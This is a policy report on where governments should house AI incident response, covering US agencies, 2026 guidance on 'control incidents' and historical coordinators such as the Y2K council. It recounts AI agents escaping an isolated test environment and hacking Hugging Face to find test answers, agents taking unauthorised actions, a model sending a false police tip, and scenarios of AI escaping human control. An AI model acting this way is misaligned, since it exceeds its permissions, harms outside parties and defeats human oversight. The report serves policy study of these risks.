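# Where governments should place AI incident response and catastrophic-risk coordination

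## What a government has to do when an AI system causes harm

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm, or nearly does, through attack, misuse, malfunction or actions nobody told it to take. The company that runs the system can handle a small incident alone, but a serious one involves several parts of government at once. The police may have to investigate a crime, cyber-defence staff have to protect networks, technical specialists have to establish what the system did, and a president or prime minister may have to decide whether to order a shutdown. Someone has to get them to act together. An office whose main job is to do this is called a coordinating body, and governments have not settled where to put one for AI. It could sit beside the head of government, in a technical agency, in the existing security and emergency agencies, or in an independent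 body that a legislature sets up by law. Its location affects whom it can reach in a crisis, who pays its staff, and how easily a later government can close it.

Officials are still working out what responding to an AI incident involves. *AI Incident Management* (2026), by Raunak and Cihon of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides incidents into two groups. The first is attacks on an AI system, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data. The second is harm caused by an AI system, either because someone misuses it (to help make a biological weapon, say) or because it malfunctions. NIST planned to update its existing cybersecurity guidance to cover the attacks. For misuse and malfunction, the paper proposes separate recommendations focused on national security and public safety.

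### Seven tasks

Guidance for companies usually divides incident management into stages such as preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. A government's stages are different because it mostly learns of incidents from others and because an elected leader may have to make the final decision.

1. Learn of the incident. The developer, the victim or an outside researcher will often notice first, so a government needs a channel through which they can tell it. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, proposed regular interviews with staff at AI companies, a hotline with trained specialists on the other end, and resident auditors inside the companies.
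2. Judge how serious it is. Somebody with technical skill has to read the evidence and compare it with thresholds that officials fixed beforehand.
3. Tell the decision-maker. The news has to reach a person with the authority to act while action can still help.
4. Order or request action. This may mean stopping a test, withdrawing a model or warning other companies. An order needs a legal power behind it. A request needs only a working relationship, but the company can refuse.
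5. Repair the damage. Services need restoring and stolen passwords need replacing, and someone has to find and notify everyone affected.
6. Investigate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that outside investigators must be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, as The Decoder reported.
7. Prepare for the next one. Officials write plans, run drills and agree in advance which agency does what.

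Judging an incident's severity and investigating it require engineers and access to the company's records. Informing the decision-maker requires being close to that person, ordering action requires legal power, and repair requires people who can go and do the work. An organisation suited to one of these tasks may be poorly suited to another, and much of the disagreement over where to place incident response stems from different views about which task a government is most likely to fail at.

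### Frequent incidents and rare catastrophes

Most of the list is incident response, which is frequent, fast and technical work. Four leading AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company. Participants at NIST's May workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, MeriTalk reported. A team that does this work well has engineers on call and stays in practice by handling cases every week, which is an argument for putting it in a technical or cyber-defence agency.

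Catastrophic-risk preparedness means planning, exercises and stockpiled capacity for rare events that could kill very many people or disable essential services. Wasil and colleagues worked through three such events: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign power's theft of a powerful model, and a public model that helps its users make biological weapons. Preparedness work is slow, and a leader gets little political credit for a disaster that did not happen. A department short of money can cancel an exercise without voters noticing. The work also crosses departments, since one emergency could involve intelligence, health and energy officials who answer to different bosses. These difficulties point towards an office with the leader's authority, or a body whose duties and budget are protected by law.

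Governments and their advisers often combine incident response with preparation for catastrophes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, named incident response, situational awareness and policy agility as the capacities a government needs for AI. Wasil and colleagues cited as a precedent the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, a White House office that Congress created in 2022 and whose name includes both jobs. Combining them is practical because nobody may know in the first hours whether an event is small or the start of something very large, both jobs rely on the same company contacts, and few officials have the technical skill for either. The danger is that staff who handle incidents every week never get round to planning for a rare catastrophe.

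### Control incidents and near misses

In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber-defence agency, published voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own to pursue a goal. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI, because an executive order directed them to (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

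*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures may be explicit or implicit, and they are meant to set the scope of the task or maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

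US law broadly defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that breaks security rules. The computer system is the target of such an incident, whereas a control incident originates with the AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery it should not touch has caused a control incident and perhaps no cybersecurity incident. Conversely, if a hacker feeds an agent hidden commands and the agent obeys, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the attack is not primarily a control incident.

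This affects where governments should place a coordinator. A cyber-defence agency that kept to the older definition would have no clear authority to handle the unauthorised payment, and an office with a remit only for control incidents would not cover the hacker or the person who asks a model for help with a weapon. The agencies also ask each company to have its own severity scale but left a common one to future work.

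### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The models escaped, though nobody had told them to leave, and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems in search of answers to the test. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. In the October vocabulary, OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident in which the intruders were AI models.

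Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and contained it itself. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, that it did not know which model was responsible, and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. Hugging Face had called the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) before OpenAI alerted it, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the two events on 20 July, and the company told the public on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

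OpenAI had had earlier chances to intervene. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led on-call staff to the hacking test, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found a deeper compromise and took the affected service offline. Testing resumed two days later. Several of these events would probably count as control incidents in their own right. In September an outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that the agents had been probing Hugging Face since at least 13 May, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

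California came closest to having a public body that had to be told of such incidents. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. But the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law leaves out the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August, nearly three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Snow was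 addressing whether the hack had to be reported, not how dangerous it had been, and the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law that might have made another agency responsible for judging the danger.

On 23 July, a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed on the incident, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED noted that no rule in force required public disclosure.

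OpenAI shut down the hacking test on 20 July and stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. Federal policy rested largely on voluntary commitments from developers, though the administration had already used export controls to hold back two models from Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, on security grounds, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Officials had some means of pressure but no routine procedure for ordering a company to stop a test. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, so its staff had to switch to a model they could run on their own machines. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An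 official with a contact at each AI company could have asked for that access on the first day, which might have helped Hugging Face sooner.

The two companies also did the repairs. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines the agents had reached and replaced the stolen credentials, while OpenAI rebuilt parts of its research network. Finding the other victims took much longer. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had notified dozens of third parties, including public agencies, about harmful or unexpected activity by its models in training and testing. Newspapers named the US departments of Commerce and Education among those affected. So parts of the federal government were waiting for a private company to work out whom its agents had affected.

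OpenAI also decided which outsiders could investigate and on what terms. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on the company's premises. The investigators had agreed to study only 26 June to 13 July and not to assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its response, Mission Local reported. Those are the questions a government would most want answered. Public investigators had to start by asking for documents. California's attorney general opened an inquiry. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who leads a subcommittee that oversees disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information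 they would need to assess its models (Business Standard, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Reuters could not establish in July whether the FBI had opened a case.

To prepare for the next incident, companies following the October practices would run drills and, after meeting their legal duties, share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, according to the National Law Review's summary. That sharing is voluntary, so OpenAI's warning signs from May and June could still have stayed inside the company under these practices.

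### Four kinds of home

The centre of government consists of the offices that serve the head of government directly, such as the White House in the United States or the Cabinet Office in the United Kingdom. A coordinating office there can speak to departments in the leader's name, but it usually has few staff, and the leader can often rearrange it at will.

A department, such as the US Department of Homeland Security, is a large permanent organisation under a minister or cabinet secretary, with its own budget, laws and thousands of employees. A government can make one department the lead agency for a kind of emergency, with other departments supporting it, but they may still resist instructions from an equal.

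A unit inside a department has a specialised job. Examples in the US are CISA, within Homeland Security, and CAISI (called CAISSI since autumn 2026), the Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier AI models. Such a unit can gather rare expertise in one place, but its head normally reaches the president or prime minister through the department's head, who also has a large say over the unit's budget.

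An independent body has a founding law that sets out its powers and gives its leaders some distance from the government of the day. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, is one example. This distance helps when the body must criticise a company or a minister, but it can hurt when the body needs a quick decision from the country's leader.

Governments can combine these arrangements. An office at the centre of government may coordinate while a department acts as lead agency, a technical unit supplies the engineers, and an independent board investigates afterwards.

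## Who does the work in the United States in December 2026

No single US agency is in charge of AI incidents. The seven tasks of incident response fall to half a dozen departments, to the AI companies and, since October 2026, to a group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force. This arrangement grew out of an AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, an executive order and a security memorandum that President Trump signed in June 2026, and guidance that three agencies issued in October 2026. None of these is a law passed by Congress, and companies take part in most of the arrangement by choice.

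| Task | Who does it now | What obliges them |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the incident | CISA takes reports of cyber incidents. CAISSI and the NSA take reports of control incidents and near misses. | Federal civilian agencies must report cyber incidents. AI companies report control incidents voluntarily. |
| Judge how serious it is | Each company uses its own severity scale. The NSA director decides which models have hacking abilities that call for special handling. | October guidance (voluntary); June order |
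| Tell the decision-maker | No agency has this as its stated job. The Super Intelligence Force reports to the president and the chief of staff. | Trump's announcement of 4 October |
| Order or request action | Companies shut down their own agents. The Commerce Department can restrict exports of a model. CISA can issue directives to civilian agencies about their own systems. | October guidance (voluntary); export-control and cybersecurity law |
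| Repair the damage | Developers and victims do most of it. A federal clearinghouse helps coordinate software patches. | Mostly voluntary |
| Investigate | The FBI handles suspected computer crimes. Companies hire auditors to check their safeguards. | Criminal law; White House Accord (voluntary) |
| Prepare for the next one | NIST writes guidance, CISA keeps response playbooks, and the government's personnel office is recruiting a reserve of outside experts. | Action Plan and June memorandum |

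### The Action Plan and the June directives

The Action Plan treats AI incidents as extra work for existing teams. In a passage that Raunak and Cihon showed at NIST's May workshop, it calls for building AI incident response into the doctrine and best practices that public and private responders already use. It assigns NIST, including CAISI, to work with industry on standards, response frameworks and equipment such as fly-away kits, the portable gear that a response team carries to a site.

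The AI Action Plan gave the Department of Homeland Security the more operational work. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, was to revise its incident playbooks so that an agency's security chief would coordinate with its chief AI officer, its privacy officials and CAISI, according to the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*. The department was also to set up a centre for sharing information about AI threats across essential industries. Cybersecurity Dive noted that earlier such centres each served a particular sector. In November 2025, four months after the plan came out, CNAS was still recommending stronger links between the agencies that would have to respond to an incident together.

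On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws (Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Six months earlier the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. But Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had called together the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Bessent described the model's abilities as a "step function change".

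The order gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian government networks. CISA was also to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The NSA, with Treasury and CISA, was to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

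NIST, which already tested models through CAISI, had only a consulting role in designing the tests and the access scheme. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office that Congress created in 2021, had a consulting role in nearly every step, though Horizon put its staff at a few dozen. The order gave the Department of Energy no task.

The Energy Department got a larger role in the second document, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI in the military, the intelligence agencies and other national-security work. Trump told the department to help plan high-security computing facilities and a test range for AI, and to apply its science programme, the Genesis Mission, to national security. The NSA's AI Security Center was to partner with willing companies to protect their technology from theft, with joint exercises and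 help in vetting staff. The director of national intelligence took charge of prioritising intelligence on foreign AI, and the personnel office was to start building a reserve of AI specialists from outside government. Treasury had a smaller role than before, helping with a joint strategy on AI risk that the National Cyber Director would review before publication. The memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department, which includes NIST.

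NSPM-11 defines AI incident response as preparing for, detecting, analysing, repairing and recovering from degraded performance or lost data in AI systems, whether caused by an attack or a malfunction. The public text never uses the term again, so it doesn't assign the job to any agency. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may do so. The definition also fits some incidents poorly, such as when a fully functioning agent breaks into another company's computers, which arguably involves neither degraded performance nor lost data for the agent.

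### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The White House announced Treasury's clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, twelve days after the order's deadline. AI models had begun finding so many software flaws that companies risked checking the same code twice or fixing minor problems while serious ones waited. A senior official told CNN that the clearinghouse would remove this duplication and confirm that reported flaws were real. The official said a team of government and industry engineers would then decide what to fix first (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

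Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon jointly run Gold Eagle. The White House declined to identify the companies taking part. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said they included developers of open-source AI models. The White House's launch statement (2026) described Gold Eagle as using "existing authorities and resources", so its participants were working with the powers and money they already had.

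CISA soon took on much of the practical work. In August it and Treasury launched a reporting tool that helps spot duplicate reports and check the rest (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026). On 17 September CISA also began hosting the successor to VINCE, a platform hosted by Carnegie Mellon University that researchers and software makers had used since 2020 to coordinate the disclosure of flaws (SC Media, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2026). CISA took on this work after losing about a third of its staff in a year, and by June it was on its third acting director, according to Horizon.

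*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that outside experts thought the government had promised too much for Gold Eagle, but that it could help organisations decide which flaws to patch first. Even if it works well, it covers only a limited part of incident response. Finding and patching software flaws can prevent an attack or stop one from spreading, but it will not establish what an escaped agent did or get it switched off.

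### The October guidance and NIST's next steps

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices that directly address agents that act without instructions. The practices are mainly for companies that train and test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* set out steps for companies testing AI agents. Before a test, a company would limit each agent's access to what its task requires and send its network traffic through a monitored gateway. Senior leaders would have to be satisfied with the risk before the test started. During the test, the company would watch both the agents and the systems they run on, and keep the agents away from the monitoring tools and logs.

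If an agent deviated from its intended behavior, the company would shut it down automatically, pause similar agents and preserve the evidence, including the model itself and records of its reasoning. It would restart the agents only after checking that its stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent had done. It would also notify anyone whose systems the agent had compromised and share timelines of the incident with their responders.

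CISA or law enforcement may be legally entitled to a report of any cyber incident. The voluntary report to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center would focus on what the AI agent did and why. One event could therefore lead to reports to three federal agencies and the police, each covering a different part of what happened.

Less of the guidance concerns victims. The opinion piece in TechRadar pointed out that none of the outside organisations that agents had reached was training or testing an agent of its own at the time, so none belonged to the agencies' intended audience. According to the same article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. The article's author has a commercial interest in the problem, but after delays this long a victim may be unable to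 limit the damage.

NIST plans further guidance on AI incidents. Its main guide to handling computer-security incidents, Special Publication 800-61, may get a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and, less certainly, a Part B on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Part B could do more than Part A to settle who is responsible for what, because it would cover cases that cyber-defence agencies don't usually handle.

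NIST also intends to create a community of specialists who would run exercises and share lessons, and to study what records companies should keep of an AI system's behaviour. Its workshop report, published in November, lists practical problems this work would have to solve. Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explained that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can use several connected services, and that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because an AI system can respond differently each time.

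In 2024 CISA brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, to rehearse responding to an AI incident. SecurityWeek reported that the exercise dealt with events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and the systems connected to it. This scope is close to the usual definition of a cyber incident and leaves out much of what the October guidance covers.

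### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

While the agencies worked on technical guidance, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia entered into a separate agreement with the White House. On 29 September they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

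The signers promised four layers of oversight. Each company would monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking in unintended ways. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, and an outside auditor would check it again. An independent committee of the board would receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixed any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a common method of testing, so audits of two companies may not be comparable.

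Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later, on 4 October, in a social-media post. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. The two lists are compatible if the shorter one includes only the group's leaders, and Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Trump named those four as its leaders. None of the four comes from Commerce or Homeland Security, the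 departments that house CAISSI and CISA.

The Force reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, so it has a more direct line to the president than any of the technical agencies. Its announced purpose is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, and to manage the government's dealings with companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. It must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Counting from the announcement, that report is due on 1 February 2027.

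The Force's legal basis and resources are less clear. The Associated Press report mentions no founding law, executive order, budget or dedicated staff. A president can ask senior officials to work together without a new law, and the four leaders could lend the Force people from their own agencies. But a group formed this way gains no power over companies, so an agency would have to use its existing powers to compel one to act.

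When the Force met on 12 November, its vice chair, Michael, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, CNA reported. Members also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other essential services to disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives companies some legal protection when they exchange information about threats, but it was due to expire in December.

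On 3 December members of the Force met the Accord's signers and set dates, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for checking that its models do not enter technical systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 minimum internal standards are to be in place, and the companies will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance, which is a weaker commitment than the others. These dates should make it easier to see whether the companies are keeping to the Accord, but they do not include a deadline for companies to start reporting incidents to the government.

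### Tasks without a clear owner

An AI company that loses control of an agent may have no obligation to tell any federal agency. The slides from NIST's workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026), define incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body. The federal government has chosen CAISSI and the NSA to receive voluntary reports of control incidents, but it has not given either the power to require them.

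A wider duty to report cyber incidents is close but not yet final. Congress passed a law in 2022 under which many operators of essential services would have to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The final rule will set which organisations the duty covers. Even a broad version would cover only cyber incidents, so some control incidents would probably fall outside it.

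It is also unclear who would declare an AI emergency. The NSA director's decision about a covered frontier model concerns its abilities before release and does not help an official judge an event already under way. A president can declare a national emergency under general law, but neither the June order nor the public text of NSPM-11 names the official who should advise that an AI incident has become one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, called for emergency protocols for cases in which human oversight fails to contain an AI system. CNAS also urged the government to plan for particular scenarios so that it could act faster. Without an agreed procedure, CISA, CAISSI, the NSA and the FBI could each hold part of the evidence and expect another agency to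 raise the alarm.

The power to order a halt is the most doubtful. Trump's June order expressly rules out using its section on frontier models to require a licence or permit for developing or releasing them. The administration has applied pressure in other ways. It imposed export controls on Anthropic, which it later lifted, and, according to CNN's Gold, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model. Under NSPM-11, national-security agencies can also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

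These measures affect who may use a model or whether the government will buy from its maker. None is designed to stop a test running on a company's own computers, and the October guidance leaves that decision to the company. If something like the July hacking test happened again, a federal official who wanted to stop it that day would probably have to call the company and ask.

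## The case for an office next to the president or prime minister

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test and spreads through other firms' computers. The FBI might want some of the affected machines to keep running so that investigators can follow the agent, while CISA wants them switched off. The FBI answers to the attorney general and CISA to the secretary of homeland security, so neither can overrule the other, and only the president has authority over both. People who want the coordinator beside the head of government argue that departments can ask each other for help in such a case, but only someone speaking for the leader can tell one of them to give way.

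Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman, championed the creation of the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). He argued that only an office inside the White House, with authority over policy and budgets, could coordinate cybersecurity across the whole government, as Frazier recounted in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (2026).

The leader also holds powers that nobody else can use. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS study of AI preparedness, reports that declaring a national emergency gives a US president access to more than 130 powers across federal law (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025). A coordinator in the same building can explain the options within the hour, whereas a warning from a testing centre may stall with an agency director or cabinet secretary.

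Wasil and colleagues call this step escalation and think it could easily fail. A junior official might receive a credible warning and not know whom to tell. A senior official might hear that a model has become very good at AI research, not see why that threatens national security, and take no action. Yet in their scenario of an AI system that rapidly speeds up AI development, the government should halt the work, secure the model and bring AI and security experts together within 48 hours.

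Some crisis exercises already assume that the White House will make the decision. For *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND ran a robot-insurgency scenario four times. The players formed a mock Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council (NSC), and had to recommend a response.

In Britain, the argument is about giving one department the lead in an emergency. A UK parliamentary committee asked witnesses at a hearing whether this was still the right model when so many risks are connected. The Cabinet Office led a 2026 review of the country's emergency capabilities. But according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), no British body has the job of working out what an AI crisis would demand of all the departments together.

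### Four forms of White House body

An NSC directorate is a small team on the staff of the president's forum for security decisions. It can call departments to a meeting and write up the options. If they disagree, it can send the dispute to the Deputies Committee, where the departments' second-ranking officials sit, and then to the Principals Committee. This makes it good at getting disputes resolved. A president can set up or close a directorate without Congress.

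A personal envoy, or "czar", is a trusted person the leader puts in charge of a single problem. A czar can start within days and call a cabinet secretary with the president's backing. But the title carries no legal power, and a later president may not want to keep the post. Frazier notes that George W. Bush put a cybersecurity coordinator in the White House and Barack Obama kept the position, but the first Trump administration eliminated it in 2018.

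A temporary task force brings together senior officials from several departments for a fixed purpose. They can use their own departments' staff and legal powers, which a czar lacks, but they must also keep doing their existing jobs. The Super Intelligence Force is the current example. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

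When Congress creates a permanent office, it writes the director's position and the office's duties into law. Frazier's model is the US trade representative. The State Department led trade negotiations through the 1950s, and Congress worried that foreign policy was steering trade decisions. In 1962 it created a special trade negotiator in the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that work directly for the president. Over the next two decades Congress and the Carter administration added money, staff and duties. By the end of the 1970s the law gave the representative "primary responsibility" for trade policy and made the representative the president's principal adviser on it. A president cannot repeal such a law alone, but can ignore the adviser's advice.

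Governments can mix these forms. The White House did so in the two efforts that supporters most like to cite, on the Year 2000 computer problem and on Ebola.

### What people have proposed for AI

Wasil and colleagues made the most direct proposal in 2024, for an AI emergency preparedness office that would forecast dangerous capabilities, stay in regular contact with AI companies, write emergency plans and coordinate other agencies. In an emergency, it would alert the president and their security advisers. Its staff would include AI specialists and people from defence, risk management and emergency planning. The office could also decide in advance what each agency would do, and its plans could include flowcharts and contact details for companies that run large data centres.

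Their model was OPPR, the White House pandemic office, but the paper does not say that the AI office must also sit in the White House. Wasil came closer to saying so in a separate 2024 essay, *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, in the Georgetown Security Studies Review. Wasil singled out OPPR's place in the Executive Office and its legal status as the president's principal adviser on pandemics, because both should help a warning reach the president quickly. Wasil also thought OPPR's duty to hold drills and clarify agencies' roles was worth copying.

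The essay lists three limits to the comparison. Scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand advanced AI models. Dangerous biological research is regulated and confined to approved facilities, while private companies that tend to move fast build the most powerful AI. AI emergencies also vary much more than pandemic threats, which all involve biological agents. An AI office would therefore need a wider range of specialists than OPPR and would depend more on companies for information.

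Later proposals are more modest. In 2025, Egan and colleagues recommended a working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the NSC and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office. The group would report regularly to Congress on new risks and policy options. Egan and colleagues wanted CAISI to be the lead agency on AI risks, so the White House group would mostly connect departments and prepare decisions.

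*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists a similar idea among the steps the United States could take immediately. A White House-led organisation, either inside OSTP or as a government-wide steering committee, would centralise AI strategy. A different executive agency would assess the dangers of advanced AI.

Frazier proposed in June 2026 to strengthen the Office of the National Cyber Director instead of creating another office. Congress would give the director primary responsibility for national cyber strategy and the lead in responding to new cyber risks, using language from the law on the US trade representative. Congress would also give the office more say over agencies' cyber spending. This would avoid the delay of building a new organisation, but it would not cover AI emergencies that have little to do with cybersecurity,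 such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

Mengesha and colleagues want governments to name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis beforehand, and to check which working relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators already exist. They are less concerned with where in government this work is done. They cite research by Chatham House, a London think tank, which found that officials built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, although they could have built them earlier. A White House office could do this work in advance, but so could an agency with a clear mandate.

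### John Koskinen and the Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs would have read the year 2000 as 1900, which could have corrupted data or crashed systems. In November 1997 Senator Robert Bennett wrote to President Bill Clinton about a lack of national leadership on the problem and suggested appointing a czar. Three months later Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion by executive order and chose John Koskinen to chair it.

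Koskinen had the rank of Assistant to the President and knew how the agencies worked from three years as deputy director for management at the White House budget office. Clinton and Vice President Al Gore had asked him to return to government for the job, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998).

The council's members came from the federal departments and agencies, which repaired their own computers. It could not order a bank or power company to fix anything, so it worked through partnerships and through regulators that already dealt with those industries. Critics thought this was too little. The economist Edward Yardeni's online book *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998) included a section headed "Clinton's New Council Too Weak."

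The council's Information Coordination Center worked around the clock from 30 December 1999 to 3 January 2000, monitoring the date change at home and abroad. On 2 January, Koskinen told reporters that no major problems had appeared in the United States or the rest of the developed world, though small businesses might still have trouble when they reopened. Federal officials called the result "a major managerial accomplishment" and said it was worth the billions of dollars spent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000).

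The president's Y2K council stayed open to watch for problems with the leap-year date of 29 February 2000. It closed that spring because its work was finished, as Nextgov reported in *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000).

It is hard to establish how much credit the council deserves. The Senate's special committee subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted", but its chairman, Bennett, had earlier asked for a czar. In an interview that USINFO published as *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen argued that the quiet New Year showed the repairs had worked, not that the danger had been imaginary. He also had to explain why developing countries had escaped serious disruption. If countries that did much less repair work had equally few failures, some of the calm must have had other causes.

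Even if the repairs prevented a disaster, the council was only one reason they got done. Committees in both houses of Congress kept up pressure and found money, and every organisation had its own reason to keep its computers running. The council plausibly added a single person who could follow progress across the government, speak for the president and press the agencies that had fallen behind.

### Ron Klain and Ebola

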